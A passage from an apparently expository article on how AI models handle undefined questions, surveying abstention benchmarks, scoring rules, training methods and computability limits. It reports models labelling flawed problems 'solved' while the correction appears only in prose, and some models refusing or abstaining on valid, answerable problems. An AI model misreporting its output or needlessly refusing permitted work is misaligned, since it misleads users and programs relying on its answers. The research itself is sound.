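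Most models rarely rejected a valid problem, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, always on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rejected impossible problems 279 times and identified the actual flaw in 275 of those cases.

Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but in 11 the model solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of the 12 failures involved the beam, where the model ignored the gauge reading and calculated the lift. An engineer might reasonably do the same, and a person reading the reply would see the correction. But in 5 of the 11 cases the correction appeared only in the prose, so a program that read only the structured answer would receive numbers marked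 "solved".

These three models recognised the flaw but gave the wrong output. Some weaker models failed to recognise it. In 14 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't check. AI raters sorted the replies into these groups, and no human expert has confirmed their labels.

### The wording of the verdict

Yang and Wang later retested four Claude models with the original status field and with a new version that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows the change from the original field to the new one.

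| Model | Pairs | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new field made three models much better overall, but Sonnet 5.5 did not improve because it already rejected most of the impossible problems. Three models solved fewer valid problems, only partly because they wrongly rejected some. Opus 4.8, for example, solved five fewer but wrongly rejected only two.

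"Cannot solve" may sound like a statement about the model, while "flawed" is clearly about the problem. But the new field also asked for a reason, which may have prompted the models to check. In the first round, Opus 4.8 didn't mention the flaw in most of its failed answers, but with the new field it rejected every impossible problem.

The retest also showed that these scores can be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or its answers vary that much.

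An answer field with no way to decline has a stronger effect. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave models a memory that contained an outdated, wrong value. Several leading models never repeated that value when they could reply in prose, but they repeated it in 72% to 100% of runs when the software required a number.

### Ill-posed mathematics and missing evidence

Flaws can be harder to find in advanced mathematics. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 99 questions that mathematicians submitted for a difficult test and reviewers rejected as ill-posed. Some contain a contradiction, some lack a necessary assumption, and some have more than one answer. A reply is marked correct only if it identifies the flaw, so a refusal that doesn't identify it gets no credit.

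Of the 11 models, the open model GLM-5 scored highest, at 49.5%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and the largest Qwen3 model 2.7%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores may be a poor guide to current ones. A low score also doesn't show whether a model missed the flaw or noticed it and answered anyway.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests newer models on questions about changes in land use, which they have to answer from satellite images. Every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence", and this is the correct reply to 12 of the questions. Each model attempted these 12 questions three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

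Some models also abstained when the evidence was sufficient. On 41 answerable questions that need a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 abstained in 8.9% and was right in 75.9% of the rest. Astra was therefore right in about 41% of all runs and wrong in 1%, while Sonnet was right in 69% and wrong in 22%. Many of Astra's abstentions were unnecessary. Across a wider group of answerable questions, it declined to answer 25 in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

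*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest collection, combines 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: false premises, missing context, unclear intent, matters of opinion, questions nobody can answer, and events after the model's training. A question about a recent event usually has an answer that the model doesn't know, so an average over all six kinds mixes undefined answers with unknown ones.

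The group measured what share of these questions each model declined to answer directly. The share ranged from nearly all in one collection of questions that nobody can answer to almost none in a medical collection. Llama 3.1 did about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels in 88% of a sample. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results mainly show that larger models of that period were not automatically better at abstaining.

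### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the problem is how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday that the model has a 1 in 365 chance of getting right. Of the ten popular tests the group examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

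Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only if p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule for classifiers on a different scale. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

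OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much the scoring rule matters. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. With a penalty of 3, the scores are −56 and −201, so both models would have done better to abstain every time. These questions all have answers, so the comparison concerns missing knowledge, not undefined inputs.

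Stating a penalty doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. Moon's rule gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is equivalent to the penalty rule, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 0, 1 and −t/(1 − t).

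At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording of the option rather than to the penalty. Moon also reports that four leading models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than a model that always abstained.

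### A scoring rule for undefined questions

The guessing argument assumes that every question has some reply that earns a point. For "What is 1/0?", this is true only if the grader accepts "undefined" as correct. If the grader counts it as an abstention, a model that works out that 1/0 has no value earns 0, the same as a model that replies "I don't know" to everything.

A rule for tests that include undefined questions should therefore treat the two replies differently. With t = 0.75, the scores could be:

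| Reply | Question with an answer | Undefined question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ordinary answer | 1 | Impossible |
| Wrong ordinary answer | −3 | −3 |
| "This has no answer" | −3 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the model's best ordinary answer is correct, and u the probability that the question is undefined. The ordinary answer has an expected score of q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3, and "this has no answer" has an expected score of 4u − 3. The model should give whichever reply has a probability above 0.75 of being correct, and otherwise reply "I don't know". If it assigns a probability of 98% to 1/0 being undefined, "this has no answer" scores 0.92 on average. If it assigns only 60% to a matrix having no inverse, the same reply scores −0.6 on average, so "I don't know" is better. "I don't know" is also the best reply for a stranger's birthday, where q is 1/365 and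 u is close to zero.

Suppose two models take a test with 80 answerable questions and 20 undefined ones. Each model gets 56 of the answerable questions right, gets 4 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 20. The first model also replies "I don't know" to all 20 undefined questions, while the second correctly identifies 18 of them as undefined and replies "I don't know" to 2. If every abstention earns 0, both models score 56 − 12 = 44. Under the rule in the table, the first still scores 44, but the second scores 62.

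Training has to penalize a model for wrongly calling a question undefined. Otherwise, the model could use the label for any hard question, much as the models Ling and colleagues tested used "Unknown". The mistake can also do more harm than "I don't know", because the user may stop looking for an answer that exists.

Applying the rule requires a test with both answerable and unanswerable questions, ideally in matched pairs. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) makes such pairs from multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with another wrong one. Because only one version of each question has a correct option, the test can count wrong answers and needless abstentions separately.

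### Training models to ask, answer conditionally or abstain

For some undefined questions, a model can do more than report that there is no answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a problem about a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the initial rate. The last 20 minutes cost $4, so the whole call costs 16r + 4 dollars, where r is the initial rate in dollars a minute. A helpful reply could give this formula or ask for the initial rate.

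In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to prefer such replies. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write replies that earn high rewards. A language model sorts each reply into one of five types, and the type determines the reply's reward in training and its score in the group's test. The examples in the table apply these types to the payphone problem.

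| Type of reply | Example | Reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "What is the initial rate?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Answers conditionally | "16r + 4 dollars" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give enough information" | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 30 cents a minute, $8.80" | −0.3 | 25 |
| Invents the fact silently | "$8.80" | −1.0 | 0 |

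To make training problems, the group started with solved ones and had a language model map how each condition contributes to the answer. The model then removed or changed a condition that the solution needs, rewrote the problem to read naturally, and checked that it no longer had a definite answer. This produced 120,000 problems. About 30% of the questions in the training mix were of this kind, and the rest had ordinary answers.

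One kind of change narrows a function's domain. The original problem defines [n], for every positive integer n, as the sum of the factors of n, and asks for 11. Since [11] is 1 + 11 = 12 and [12] is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, the answer is 28. The altered problem defines [n] only for n below 10, so [11] has no value. In the example reply, a model applies the definition anyway and answers 28.

The group compared four versions of Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. The first column of scores comes from 274 problems with missing or altered conditions, and the other columns show accuracy on ordinary mathematics.

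| Training | Missing information (0–100) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up examples only | 22.8 | 83.7 | 75.2 | 37.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
| Reward for correct answers and "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0 | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| Reward for asking, conditional answers and abstaining | 51.7 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 64.2 |

The new reward gives the highest score on missing information and loses less accuracy on ordinary problems than the "I don't know" reward. But a model that always abstained would score 50 on the first test, so 51.7 is not impressive. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 57.2. The test also uses the same categories as the reward, which favours the new method. GPT-5, without the special training, scored 20.1 on this test.

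Models trained on a larger share of incomplete problems lose more accuracy on ordinary ones. In shorter training runs, increasing the share from 10% to 50% raised the missing-information score from 28.3 to 53.2, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 92.5% to 82.1%. The scores do not separate the loss due to needless abstention from the loss due to wrong answers.

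Some developers train models to abstain by using a single label. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training data that use "IDK" for factual questions without a reliable answer. These include questions about current statistics with no date given, and questions whose answers depend on an unnamed source. This training teaches a model to abstain on such questions, but not to ask for the missing date or source.

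### Learning to abstain from one problem

Li and Gu found that a model may need very little training to abstain more often. Qwen3-4B often identifies in its written reasoning that a problem lacks a necessary fact, but it still invents an answer in more than 40% of those cases. It abstains much more often if the prompt tells it to answer only when the question is answerable, so the researchers trained it to behave as if that instruction were always present.

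Li and Gu's method uses two copies of the model, a student that is trained and a teacher that stays fixed. The student's prompt contains only the payphone problem, while the teacher's also contains the instruction to abstain if the problem is unanswerable. The student generates a reply, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. Li and Gu repeated this for ten training steps of 32 replies each, using only the payphone problem, and then tested the student without the instruction on 744 other questions.

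| Version of Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions solved (%) | Abstained when unanswerable (%) | Needless abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3 | 74.8 | 0.6 |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0 | 76.7 | 0.9 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1 | 86.1 | 3.2 |

The gains extended to history and graduate-level science, so the model learned more than a rule about telephone charges. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3.5 points, about as much as needless abstention rose. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on that version instead, abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 45.8%, so the improvement depended on the rate being missing.

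The improvement also depended on which problem was used for training. Li and Gu ranked 599 unanswerable problems by how much the teacher and student disagreed, and trained a separate model on each of six. The two lowest-ranked of the six produced almost no improvement. But the payphone problem ranked only 541st and gave better results than any of the six, so the ranking does not reliably identify the best example.

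### Training to fail gracefully

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to abstain on problems that are too hard for them. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns c, and a wrong answer earns 0, with c between 0 and 1. This is the penalty rule with t = c, expressed on Moon's scale.

With standard reinforcement learning, this reward can produce a model that always abstains. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model abstains 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and fails 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.402. Training changes the logit for success in proportion to the probability of success times the amount by which the reward for success exceeds the average, which gives 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), or about 0.006. Because the model succeeds so rarely, training does little to make it attempt answers more often.

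The group instead maximises

(1 − c) · log(probability of success) + c · log(1 − probability of error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the pressure to try doesn't disappear. In the same example, the adjustment to the success logit is about 0.594, roughly a hundred times as large. If every attempt at a problem in a batch fails, only the second term has an effect, and it pushes the model towards abstaining. The model can therefore learn, without labels, which problems it can't solve.

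Arora and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B to follow instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful". On problems from the AIME contest, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, but the model had been solving at most 20.9% of the problems, so this was at least about 15% of its correct answers. It also abstained on at least 73% of the problems. This is a good tradeoff for a model that usually fails if wrong answers are harmful.

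These contest problems all have answers, so the training is about unknown answers rather than undefined questions, but it still had some effect on undefined ones. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard chat version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.590. The score counts all abstentions alike, so it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a flawed question from a hard one.

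### Whether reasoning training helps or harms

Reasoning might help a model find a flaw in a question, but reasoning training usually rewards correct answers to answerable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models did better on mathematics and science but abstained 24% less on average on questions where they should have abstained. Their written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out.

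Letting a model reason for longer did not help either. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning limit of s1.1, one of the two models, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit increased, accuracy on answerable problems rose, while abstention stayed level on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. More reasoning effort had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1. When Son and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, the share of hard problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, but the share of ill-posed questions it identified at least once fell from 60.6% to 52.5%.

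Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example replies and human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then made abstention worse. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers affects how a model handles questions that don't have them.

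The experiments by Tong and colleagues partly support this. When they rewarded Qwen3-8B only for correct answers, its score on missing information fell from 22.8 to 8.7. However, they had first warmed up the model on their synthetic data, so part of the drop may come from the model forgetting what it learned there. Llama 3.1-8B had no warm-up, and its score rose slightly under the same reward, from 3.3 to 6.2.

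Rewarding correct answers didn't remove Qwen3-8B's ability to abstain either. The researchers gave the model a collection of unanswerable word problems and told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. It did so 72.6% of the time before this training and 74.1% after. The training seems to have changed how the model behaved without that instruction more than its ability to recognise unanswerable problems.

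Other rewards can improve abstention, as in the experiments on efficient reasoning described earlier. A model can also be good at solving problems and still reliably reject impossible ones. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 of Yang and Wang's separate valid problems in each of three runs and rejected all 30 impossible ones.

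## Computability limits on a model that may abstain

Better training can bring a model closer to abstaining on exactly the undefined questions. For some tasks, no model can fully achieve this, because no program can. The proofs of this rest on ideas from the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing worked out what programs can and cannot compute.

### A function with no computable total extension

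A program may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a partial function, defined only on the inputs where it stops. A partial function is computable if some program computes it. Programs are pieces of text, so one can number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give a program its own number as input.

Assume all outputs are whole numbers, and define f(e) as one more than the output of program e on input e. If program e never stops on that input, f(e) is undefined. Suppose program 0 always outputs 5, program 1 doubles its input, and program 2 never stops. Then f(0) is 6, f(1) is 3, and f(2) is undefined. The function f is computable, because a program can read e, simulate program e on input e, and add one to the result.

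Now suppose that program k computes a total extension of f, so it always stops and agrees with f wherever f has a value.

1. Program k stops on the input k with some output v.
2. By the definition of f, f(k) = v + 1.
3. Program k agrees with f at k, so its output there is v + 1.

This would make v equal to v + 1, so no such program exists. This is called a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of a table with a row for each program and a column for each input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* uses the same function to show that a program able to simulate every other program can't stop on every input.

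So no program that always answers is right everywhere f is defined. In other words, f has no computable total extension, unlike division, which can be extended by setting x/0 = 0. Patching a program doesn't help. If a program outputs 7 on its own number, the correct value is 8. A programmer can add a line that returns 8 for that input, but the patched program has a different number and gives the wrong answer on that number.

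Each program that always stops is wrong about f infinitely often. Adding useless instructions to it gives infinitely many programs that behave identically but have different numbers. At each of those numbers, f is one more than the output they all give.

So no program can recognise every undefined input of f. If one could, another program could output 0 for those inputs and compute f for the rest, which would give a total extension. This is a version of Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops.

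Recognizing which questions have answers can be impossible even when answering them is easy. Let g(e) be 1 if program e stops when given its own number as input, and undefined otherwise. A program that always outputs 1 is right wherever g is defined. But g is defined on the same inputs as f, so no program can tell for every input whether g is defined there.

### Adding "abstain" as an output

A program that outputs a wrong number at k could output "abstain" there instead. Imamura (2026) works out how much this helps in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*. Imamura's systems always stop, and they answer Yes, No or Abstain to questions of the form "Is x in S?", where S is a fixed set of whole numbers. The results depend only on the systems' inputs and outputs, so they apply to both neural networks and hand-written programs.

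A system is sound if all its Yes and No answers are correct. It covers a set D if it answers Yes or No to the question about every member of D. A system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing, so the question is how much a sound system can cover.

The answer depends on inseparable sets. Let A and B be sets of numbers with no member in common. A third set separates them if it contains all of A and none of B. It may or may not include numbers outside both. A and B are computably inseparable if no program can decide membership in any separating set.

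For example, let A contain the number of every program that outputs 0 on its own number, and let B contain the number of every program that outputs 1 on its own number. Suppose program c decides a separating set, which contains all of A and none of B, by outputting 1 for members and 0 for everything else. If c outputs 1 on its own number, then c is in B and so outside the set, and it should have output 0. If c outputs 0, then c is in A and so inside the set, and it should have output 1. Either way c is wrong, so no such program exists.

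Imamura's lemma connects these sets to abstention. Suppose a system outputs Yes for every member of A and No for every member of B. The set of all numbers for which it outputs Yes then contains all of A and none of B, so it separates them. If the system is a program that always stops, another program can decide membership in this set by running the system and checking whether the output is Yes. This second program treats Abstain as No, so giving the system the option to abstain does not change the result.

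To prove the theorem, take an inseparable pair of sets, each of which a program can list one member at a time, such as A and B above. Let S be everything outside B, so the correct answer is Yes for every member of A and No for every member of B. If a program that always stops were sound and covered both sets, it would yield a computable set separating them, so no such program exists. Imamura does not present this as new computability theory, since the existence of inseparable pairs is a classical result. The paper's contribution is to restate that result as a trade-off between errors and coverage.

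The gap in coverage must also be infinite. If a sound system abstained on only finitely many members of A and B, a programmer could add a table with the correct answers to those questions and get full coverage. A programmer can also add the correct answer to any one question this way, so there is no single question that every sound system has to decline.

### Provable and refutable sentences

Arithmetic provides a natural inseparable pair. Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Let A be the sentences that these axioms prove, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and let B be the sentences that they refute, such as 2 + 2 = 5. If the axioms are consistent, no sentence is in both sets. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some sentences are in neither. For those sentences, the question "Do the axioms prove or refute this?" has no ordinary answer.

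The set of provable sentences and the set of refutable sentences are computably inseparable, so no program that always stops can output Yes for every provable sentence and No for every refutable one. This holds even though each of these sentences has a finite proof or refutation that a program can check.

A program can still answer for some sentences by generating proofs in order of length. It outputs Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence, outputs No if it finds a refutation, and abstains when it reaches a time limit. This program is sound, and a longer limit increases its coverage. The limit could depend on the sentence, but no program can calculate a limit that is long enough for every provable or refutable sentence, because a search up to that limit would always stop and would answer Yes or No correctly for all of them.

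The program therefore abstains both on sentences that the axioms leave open and on sentences whose proof is too long for the search. The task defines no answer for the first kind. The second kind has an answer, but the program didn't find it, and its output is the same in both cases. A system with separate outputs for "the axioms don't settle this" and "I ran out of time" could be right whenever it used the first, but it would still have to use the second on infinitely many provable or refutable sentences.

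### A program that may run forever

Without the time limit, the program eventually finds every proof and every refutation, so it is right about every sentence in A and B. It runs forever on any other sentence.

| Program | Provable sentence | Refutable sentence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a time limit | Yes or Abstain | No or Abstain | Abstain |
| Search with no limit | Yes | No | Never stops |
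| Ideal system (impossible) | Yes | No | Abstain |

If a sentence is undefined, the unlimited search runs forever instead of returning "undefined", just as a search for a value of 1/0 never ends. A chatbot that chooses its tokens by a fixed rule and has a length limit always stops, so the restriction on the time-limited search also applies to it.

Letting a program run forever doesn't help with every task. A machine that could look up whether any given program stops, which no real computer can do, could sort sentences into provable, refutable and neither. But Imamura's theorem also covers such machines, because some harder pairs of sets are inseparable even for them. An ordinary program that may run forever can't correctly classify every member of a harder pair either. If it could, the machine could separate the pair by looking up whether the program stops on each input, then giving the program's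 answer where it does and Abstain where it doesn't.

### Abstaining when others can see the answer

An abstaining system can also miss answers that a person can work out easily. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. They prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted can't always match human reasoning.

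An accurate system must sometimes abstain on a question that has an answer, as a program built in the style of Turing's proof shows. Program P queries the system about whether P will ever stop. If the answer is "P never stops", P stops immediately. Otherwise, including when the system abstains, P runs forever. Both "P stops" and "P never stops" would therefore be false answers, so an accurate system has to abstain, and P runs forever. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can prove in one line that P never stops, but the system can't give that answer because P would then stop.

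This result depends on the very demanding standard that a system must match people on every task. P also defeats only the system it consults. A second system could report that P never stops, but someone could write another program to defeat that system.

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) deals with a different demand, that a system which answers a question correctly should also answer every rewording of it correctly. According to the summary in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), such a system makes infinitely many errors on some kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic, if it always answers. The 2024 paper also proves that a trustworthy system exists for these problems if it may say "I don't know". The 2026 paper does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because it does not claim that current models are this consistent.

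### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Abstention also matters in a dispute about hallucination, where a language model presents a false answer as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can eliminate it. In their formal setting, every input has exactly one correct output, so no inputs are undefined, and some program can compute the correct outputs. They define a language model as a program that always stops and that passes through a series of states as it trains on correct examples. The model hallucinates if every state gives a wrong output for at least one input.

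The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a program can list every training state of a group of models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. For each input sᵢ, the proof defines the correct output to be one that differs from the outputs of h₀, h₁, …, hᵢ on that input. Each model hᵢ is then wrong on sᵢ and every later input, so it is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

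In this construction, the models come first and the truth is then chosen to contradict them. This proves that no training procedure can learn every computable function from examples, but not that a given model must be wrong about the actual world. Xu and colleagues do draw that further conclusion, arguing that their formal world is part of the real one.

A better argument applies to some specific tasks. No program can correctly decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, follows from another, so any system that always answers such questions is sometimes wrong. Other tasks take too long, such as listing every string of a given length that uses only a and b. There are more than a trillion such strings of 40 characters, and the number doubles with each extra character. A model whose running time grows more slowly than that can't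 list them all once the strings are long enough.

Xu and colleagues also consider models that say "I don't know". They note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but that a model that answers any unseen question will be wrong in some formal world. They are right, but that world can again depend on the model. In ordinary arithmetic, the proof search with a time limit answers infinitely many unseen questions, all correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the diagonal argument that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible", which is therefore too strong for models that may abstain.

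Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors of real models. They strengthen the argument by proving that there is a single truth about which every possible language model is wrong infinitely often. But they object that infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask the first question on an endless list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that knows only the first ten answers is wrong about infinitely many questions, but users ask one of those less than 0.1% of the time.

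Suzuki and colleagues' positive theorem assumes that training questions and users' questions come independently from the same probability distribution, and that every training answer is acceptable. With enough examples, the probability of a hallucination can then be made as small as one likes. The proof uses a program that memorises every training example and returns an empty string for any question it hasn't seen. There are only finitely many short questions, so a large enough training set will probably include nearly all of those that users are likely to ask.

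| | Xu and colleagues | Suzuki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | Exactly one per input, which some program can compute | At least one per input, by any rule |
| Frequency of each question | Plays no part | The same in training and in use |
| Training examples | Any finite number, all correct | As many as the proof needs, all acceptable |
| Conclusion | For some truth, a model is wrong on infinitely many inputs | The probability of a wrong output can be as small as one likes |

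Both theorems are true, because one counts wrong inputs and the other measures how often they come up. The second describes what users experience more closely, but it requires an impractical amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula in the proof gives more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues say that such numbers are unavoidable without assumptions about the structure of language or of the truth. They conclude that hallucinations in practice are due to the data or the algorithm, not to an innate limit. This is a fair reply to the diagonal argument, but needing more data than anyone could ever collect is also a limit.

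In this framework, every question has at least one acceptable output, which can be a statement that the question has no ordinary answer. For example, the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and a reply that says so counts as correct. Abstention does not count as correct, since the memorising program's empty string is normally treated as a hallucination. If the empty string were treated as abstention, the program would never hallucinate, even with a small training set, and more data would only increase its coverage.

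### Tasks that escape these limits

Many undefined inputs, such as 1/0, are easy to recognise. Imamura points out that some whole theories are also decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any sentence in them is true. One is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no general multiplication, and can express sentences such as "every number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some y". Another is the theory of real numbers with both addition and multiplication. Deciding a theory may still be impractical. Xu and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the time needed for Presburger arithmetic grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence.

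The theorems also concern infinite families of questions. If questions have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and some table contains the right reply to each, including "undefined" where that is correct. The table may be far too large to store, and perhaps nobody knows how to fill it in, but computability theory doesn't rule it out.

Worst-case theorems also don't predict how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask. Some models rejected few of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems, but others rejected them all, so undecidability can't explain the low rejection rates.

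## What is lost when undefined inputs are given labels

Setting 1/0 to 0 does little harm in Lean because everyone already knows which function division is. A model that learns from examples has to find the right function among many candidates. If the candidates are undefined on some inputs, giving them labels there can turn a set of candidates that is easy to learn into one that no algorithm can learn.

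### Learning from examples

In learning theory, a concept is a function that labels each input 0 or 1, and a class is a set of candidate concepts. The learner is given the class but not which of its concepts is the true one. It receives correctly labeled inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and has to label new inputs from the same distribution. The class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, some number of examples gives the learner an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number has to work for every concept in the class and every distribution.

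Whether this is possible depends on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if its concepts give those inputs every possible combination of labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and each concept gives the label 1 to every number from some cut-off upwards. There are four concepts, which label the three inputs 111, 011, 001 and 000. The class shatters {2}, because 2 can get either label. It doesn't shatter {1, 2}, because no concept gives 1 the label 1 and 2 the label 0. The other pairs fail for the same reason, so the VC dimension is 1. For concepts that give the label 1 inside an interval of the number line and 0 outside it, the VC dimension is 2, because two points can get any combination of labels,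 but an interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one.

If a class shatters 1,000 equally likely inputs, 100 examples reveal at most 100 labels and leave at least 900 undetermined. If coin flips chose the true labels, the learner would get at least 450 of the 1,000 wrong on average. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so no number of examples is enough. A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

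### Partial concepts

*A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) extends this theory to concepts that take the values 0, 1 or ⋆, where ⋆ means undefined. The distribution produces only inputs on which the true concept is defined. The definition of VC dimension stays the same, and only combinations of 0s and 1s count towards shattering.

*Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (Cheung, Hatami and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether someone approves of various political positions. The person may have no firm opinion on some positions, and their past votes may not help predict how they would vote on those. The task can become learnable if either prediction is acceptable for those positions.

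Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class, like an ordinary one, is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) adds that the only help a learner needs is yes-or-no answers about whether some concept in the class fits a given set of labelled examples.

A disambiguation of a partial class replaces every ⋆ with 0 or 1, extending each partial concept to a total one. If the resulting class has finite VC dimension, any method that learns it also learns the partial class. Alon and colleagues prove that some learnable partial classes have no such disambiguation, by constructing one with VC dimension 1 whose disambiguations all have infinite VC dimension.

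### Why filling in the gaps adds complexity

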